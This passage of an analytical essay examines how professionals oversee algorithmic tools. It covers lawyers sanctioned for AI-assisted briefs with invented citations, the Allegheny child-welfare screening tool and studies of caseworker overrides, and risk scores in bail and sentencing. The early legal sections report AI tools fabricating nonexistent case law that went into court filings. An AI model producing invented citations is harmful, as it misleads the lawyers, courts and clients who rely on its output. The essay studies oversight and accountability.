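The American Bar Association applied the profession's ethics rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do, and how much they must check its output depends on the tool and the task. Managers must set clear policies on AI. Supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that lawyers and other staff follow the rules, which includes training them. Under the opinion, a lawyer who spends 15 minutes instructing a tool to draft a document can charge for those minutes and for reviewing the draft, but not for the hours saved. The opinion is only advisory, but most states base their binding rules on the association's model rules.

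Courts have punished lawyers whose signatures were on AI-assisted filings, as well as the lawyers who used the AI. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and a colleague signed the brief without reading the cases, several of which did not exist. The judge ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a lawyer used the AI platform of Morgan & Morgan, a large injury firm, and eight of the nine cases cited in the motion did not exist. The judge fined that lawyer $3,000 and two others, whose signatures were on the motion, $1,000 each.

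In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer at one firm used AI to outline a brief and sent the outline to another firm, where nobody checked the citations before they went into the brief. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong. The court-appointed official hearing the dispute found the argument persuasive until he looked up the cases. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000 but did not punish any individual lawyer.

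In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), an Alabama federal judge removed three lawyers from the case, including the head of their practice group, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the state bar. She reasoned that fines and embarrassment were not working, because there were so many earlier cases to cite. She did not sanction their firm, Butler Snow, because it had taken reasonable precautions, including a policy on AI.

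Some other courts have gone beyond small fines. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case over three filings and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. In New York, a judge imposed sanctions that ended a case and ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Ending a case is a strong deterrent, but it also punishes a client who may not have known that the lawyer was using AI.

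### Why an easy check has not stopped the errors

Lawyers keep filing invented citations, even though they can find out in a minute or two whether a case exists, their duty to check is clear, and opposing lawyers are keen to find mistakes. Hospitals have no equally quick and certain test for a sepsis alert.

One reason is that the person who signs often did not do the research. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had violated professional conduct rules. One was local counsel, a lawyer admitted in the state who files alongside lawyers from elsewhere. He said he had received the brief at the last minute, but took responsibility for its errors. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two. That seems fair, but a local lawyer with an hour to read a brief can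 do little more than sign it. The co-counsel in *Lacey* had more opportunity to check, but each firm could assume that the other had done it, as hospital departments can when they share the job of testing a tool.

Checking every citation also takes time. If a brief cites 30 cases and each takes three minutes to look up, checking them all takes 90 minutes, or $450 at $300 an hour. If one unchecked brief in 100 contains an invented case that somebody catches, checking saves money only if being caught costs the lawyer more than $45,000. A $3,000 fine is far below that. Damage to the lawyer's reputation may well make up the difference, but a lawyer with a deadline that evening may not think about it. A lawyer on a fixed fee also can't bill the client for the extra 90 minutes.

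Looking up a case also shows only that it exists. The Massachusetts filings cited fictitious cases and also misstated what courts had decided. Catching misstatements requires reading the decision, which may take half an hour. Software that flags nonexistent cases would therefore remove the most embarrassing errors but leave the subtler ones, which opponents are less likely to notice.

Butler Snow's lawyers broke the firm's policy, so having a policy doesn't ensure that anyone checks the cited cases. A firm could instead refuse to file a brief until someone other than the drafter has opened every cited decision and noted the page that supports the argument. This would work like a second reading in radiology, and the note would show who had checked what.

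The number of sanctions doesn't measure how common the problem is. Courts can count only the invented cases that somebody catches, and nobody knows how many briefs lawyers write with AI. The number could rise even as lawyers became more careful, if more of them used the tools.

### The Allegheny tool and its wrong scores

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When someone reports a concern about a child, a call screener gathers information and recommends whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending an investigator to the family. A supervisor makes the final decision, which could frighten a family with a needless investigation or leave a child in danger without one.

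The first version of the tool combined two models. One estimated the chance that the county would remove a child from home within two years if it investigated, and the other estimated the chance of another report within two years if it didn't. Staff saw a single score from 1 to 20, which was the highest that any child in the report received from either model. If a child scored 18 or more for removal, the tool displayed a "mandatory" screen-in, which a supervisor could override by documenting a reason.

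For more than a year, some of the tool's scores were wrong because a fault often made it read parts of a family's history as zero. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw between August 2016 and December 2017 with scores recalculated later. It covered 11,802 reports in which staff were free to decide. The fault provided rare evidence, because nobody could ethically run an experiment that showed wrong scores to people deciding about real children.

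Staff used the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports before and after its introduction, but chose different ones. Among reports whose recalculated score was high enough for a mandatory screen-in, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

They also resisted many of its errors. They screened in 66% of all the reports that the tool labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that should not have had the label. If they had relied only on what the tool displayed, the two figures would have been about the same. They did better still when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families in the first group and 15% of those in the second.

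This is some of the best field evidence that professionals can catch a tool's mistakes, but it has limits. De-Arteaga and colleagues counted a score as wrong if it differed from the recalculated score, not if it failed to predict what happened to the child. Many of the errors were small, and a family wrongly labelled mandatory might still have had a fairly high risk. Some recalculated scores also included facts that had changed after the call, such as who the suspected perpetrator was. A screener who had heard the caller's account might therefore seem to have corrected a fault when the records had only been updated later. The researchers thought such changes mattered much less than the fault.

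Staff still had the caller's account and the original records, so they could see a family's history even where the model's data had a zero. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people hired later would do as well. When other researchers visited in 2021, at least four of the nine call screeners they met had never done the job without the tool.

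### How call workers used and discounted the scores

Those visits produced two studies. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors over about 37.5 hours. The workers often had information that the model lacked. In one case, a high score seemed to come mainly from a father's record, but the father was in jail and had no contact with the child, so the workers overrode the score. In other cases, separated parents kept reporting each other during a custody fight, and each new report could push the score up.

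Most of the workers knew little about how the tool calculated a score. Its designers and administrators had deliberately told them little, for fear that they would adjust the data to get the score they wanted. To learn how it worked, the workers bet on what the score would be, or ran the tool with and without a family member to see what changed. Several wrongly concluded that more people in a report always meant a higher score, when in fact more children lowered it. One supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the data. Duke's nurses didn't understand their sepsis model's calculations either, but they had a sheet listing its known limits, and physicians could examine the patient.

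The county also counted how often workers overrode mandatory screen-ins. Workers had attended or heard about monthly meetings on these counts, and one supervisor said that "someone's watching". Some admitted agreeing with the tool against their own judgement. Workers had to explain each override in writing. Those who used this to report a problem said that the replies mostly defended the score, and some gave up. The supervisor's approval was supposed to be a check on the tool, but the county had made it easier to agree with the tool than to override it. The county could have learned more by following up a sample of overrides to see which had been right.

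Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, asked what would have happened if the county, which has never let the tool decide alone, had automatically investigated every family with a score of 15 or more. They found that supervisors overrode the mandatory label for 21% of the children who had it. After the study appeared, the county supplied corrected data, and the researchers repeated their analysis in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

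| | Original data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone: Black children screened in | 71.0% | 67.9% |
| Tool alone: white children screened in | 51.0% | 50.0% |
| Workers with the tool: Black children screened in | 61.8% | 50.2% |
| Workers with the tool: white children screened in | 52.8% | 43.1% |
| Accuracy of the tool alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accuracy of workers with the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |

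In both versions, the gap between Black and white children was less than half as large when workers made the decisions. But the corrected data show a gap of 7.8 percentage points before the county introduced the tool and 7.1 afterwards. The workers kept the tool from widening the gap but barely narrowed it. Equal rates aren't necessarily right, because children in one group may face more danger.

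The accuracy comparison reversed, and Stapleton and colleagues concluded that these data could not show whether the workers or the tool were more accurate. Their measure counted an investigation as correct if the county removed the child within two years or received another report within two months. An investigation that prevented both by persuading a parent to accept help would count as a mistake. Workers also told Kawakami and colleagues that they were trying to judge whether a child was safe now, which is a different question from what might happen over two years.

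*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that senior call screeners in Allegheny County screened in more reports than junior and temporary screeners, even when the reports were similar and had the same score. A family's chance of being investigated therefore depends partly on which screener takes the call. The county's human services department lists more consistent use of data among its main aims for the tool (Allegheny County DHS, 2024).

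### What has become of the tool

In November 2018 the county introduced a second version of the tool, which stopped using records of public benefits and added birth records and the broad type of allegation. As of October 2026, the department said on its website that the tool was in use and that it had helped other places that were considering one (Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*). Los Angeles County and Illinois dropped privately developed tools after short trials, according to Cheng and colleagues.

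Several people filed civil rights complaints about the Allegheny tool in the autumn of 2022. According to an Associated Press story carried by the Pittsburgh radio station WESA (2023), US Justice Department lawyers had encouraged complaints about possible bias against people with disabilities. The department does not appear to have announced any outcome.

Allegheny County DHS's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* takes a favourable view, citing research in which the racial gap in investigations of the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6% to 1.8%, and the gap in removals after an investigation fell from 4.3% to 1.2%. The first figure can be true even though the overall gap barely moved, because it covers only the highest-risk reports. The county chose the tool and has defended it for years, so its summary should be read alongside independent work. But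 the county has opened its offices and data to researchers who criticised it, which few agencies do.

### Whether children are safer

A trial in another US county gives better evidence on whether such a tool protects children. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied a similar tool from the same lead developer. Teams of about five workers met each morning to decide which reports to investigate. The trial covered 4,681 families, and for a randomly chosen set of them, the team could look at a score from 1 to 20. Use was optional, and teams looked at the score in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

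The researchers then checked hospital records, which the agency had no part in creating. Admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score. These teams investigated the same share of families overall as teams without the score, and they did not investigate more of the children with high scores. They chose better in other ways, and their notes suggest this was because the score already summarised a family's history, so they spent more of the discussion on what had changed at home.

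This result complicates the usual measures of reliance, because a researcher who counted only how often the teams agreed with the score might conclude that they were ignoring it. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found something close to that in verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores, disregarded those in the middle and rarely changed a decision to match the score. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm relied too much on history and lacked context. Teams in the trial had similar habits, yet fewer children were injured.

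Grimon and Mills also estimate that teams using the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. They couldn't test this directly because letting the tool decide alone was neither legal nor practical. Racial disparities in harm seemed to shrink, but that result could be due to chance, and only 4% of the children were Black. The trial has these limits, but Sepsis Watch has had no comparable trial.

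### Judges who receive risk scores

At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether someone charged with a crime can go home before trial and on what terms. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool that many US courts use, scores the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. It uses nine facts, such as age, pending charges and past convictions.

*Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received an algorithm's assessment of the defendant in only some cases. The assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on how defendants behaved afterwards. There were hints that the judge became more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores, which would widen an existing difference. The trial found little effect on racial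 differences.

Grimon and Mills point out that this trial involved only one judge, so another judge might respond differently. But the small effect isn't surprising, because the judge could already see most of the nine facts in the file and the score added little information.

Studies of whole court systems cover many more judges but are less reliable about causes. In several summarised by De-Arteaga and colleagues, risk scores either had no effect on the number of people in jail or reduced it much less than the sharp drop reformers had hoped for, largely because judges varied so much in how far they followed the tools. In Kentucky, Alex Albright found that judges overrode recommendations for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black. According to Cheng and colleagues, Albright's results suggest that decisions became more racially unequal than they had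 been before the tool, and more unequal than the tool's own recommendations. In Allegheny, overrides narrowed the racial gap that the tool alone would have produced. Discretion can therefore reduce a tool's bias or add to it, and an agency has to measure which is happening.

People in Maryland sometimes miscalculated the sentence that official guidelines recommended, which created an accidental test similar to Allegheny's. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but were more likely to go along with mistakenly low ones for violent offences.

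### Why a judge's mistakes are hard to identify

Suppose a tool correctly estimates that each of 100 defendants has a 30% chance of arrest for a new crime if released. If the judge releases them all, about 30 will be arrested, and a newspaper can name each one. If the judge detains them all, about 70 people who would not have been arrested will lose their freedom, and nobody can tell which ones they are. A judge who worries about criticism therefore has a reason to detain too many people.

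Unnecessary detentions are harder to identify than a doctor's false alarms, because nobody can observe how a detained person would have behaved if released. An unnecessary scan produces a normal result, which the hospital can count.

Imai and colleagues deal with this by defining three groups of defendants: those who would not be arrested again whatever the judge decided, those who would be arrested again regardless, and those who would be arrested again only if the judge was lenient. Strict conditions prevent crime only in the last group. Nobody can tell which group a particular defendant belongs to, because each defendant gets only one decision. The researchers could estimate the size of each group only by assuming that the recorded facts captured everything that affected both the judge's decision and the defendant's later behaviour. That is a strong assumption when the judge has also heard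 the lawyers and seen the defendant.

The recorded outcomes are also doubtful measures of crime or flight. An arrest isn't proof of a crime, and people in heavily policed neighbourhoods are more likely to be arrested for the same behaviour. Someone who misses court may have fled, or may just have missed the bus. By contrast, experts who dispute a sepsis label at least agree that it is meant to describe the patient's physical condition.

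Judges also pursue aims that a risk score leaves out. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied sentencing in Virginia, where judges often departed from a risk-assessment tool's recommendations to be lenient with young defendants. Youth raises the risk of reoffending, so these decisions look like errors if only risk matters, but many people would call them just. The tool did not reduce imprisonment or detectably improve public safety, and following it strictly would have meant harsher sentences for young defendants.

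Defendants can contest a risk score more openly than most patients can, but not always effectively. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a man sentenced to six years in prison in Wisconsin objected that he couldn't examine a commercial tool's method because it was a trade secret. The state's supreme court let judges keep using such scores, as long as the score didn't determine the sentence and came with written warnings about its limits. This resembles developers' standard answer in medicine, that a professional makes the final decision, but the judge couldn't see how the tool weighed the facts either.

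### What carries over from medicine

Across these fields, overrides help most when the professional knows something the tool doesn't. Allegheny's call screeners had that advantage because they heard the caller. A bail judge who reads the same facts as the tool has less to add about risk, though still a good deal about fairness. Lawyers have the best independent source, a legal database, but it helps only if someone checks it. Institutions should therefore ask what their professionals will know that the tool doesn't, and whether they will have time to use that knowledge.

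Institutions outside medicine can also test people and tools together. Grimon and Mills did so in a trial larger than many in hospitals, without slowing the agency's work. Feedback matters both in medicine and outside it. Duke's monthly committee changed the Sepsis Watch workflow after staff complained, while workers in Allegheny stopped reporting problems because they thought nobody would act on them.

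Licensing is often a weaker check on child-protection workers than on doctors or lawyers. Lawyers can lose their licences, as doctors can, and a bar authority is independent of the firm that bought the software. Many US child-protection agencies don't require call takers to be licensed. These workers then answer mainly to their employer, which also chose the tool and may be counting how often they override it. If a child dies after a supervisor rejects a high score, the agency can blame the supervisor, who becomes a moral crumple zone. If the supervisor accepts a wrong score and the county needlessly investigates a family, the family may never learn that there was a score. In Allegheny, even the investigators who visit families don't see it. An outside reviewer with access to the scores, such as an ombudsman, could do some of what a licensing board does for doctors.

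Much of the medical debate about liability also assumes that someone can sue and that an insurer will pay. This is true for lawyers, whose clients can sue for malpractice. But US judges are immune from damages claims over their judicial decisions, and the law often protects child-protection staff too. Judges and child-protection staff may still make better decisions if they record an opinion before seeing the tool's result, but they can't expect this to save them money in court, and no insurer will require it.

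Outcome data make the greatest difference. A hospital can estimate how many sick patients its tool misses and switch it off if the figure is too high. A child-protection agency can do part of this if it links its records to hospital records, as Grimon and Mills did. Courts can count how many released defendants are arrested again, but they can't work out how often a "high risk" label is wrong among the people they detain, because they can't observe what those people would have done if released. Clear outcomes don't guarantee good practice, however. Some lawyers still don't check whether a cited case exists, although they could find out for certain.

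When outcomes can't show whether a decision was right, people have to judge it by the reasons given at the time. Even if nobody will ever know what the defendant would have done, an appeal court reviewing a bail decision can check whether the facts behind the risk score were correct, whether the defence had a chance to dispute them, and what else the judge considered.
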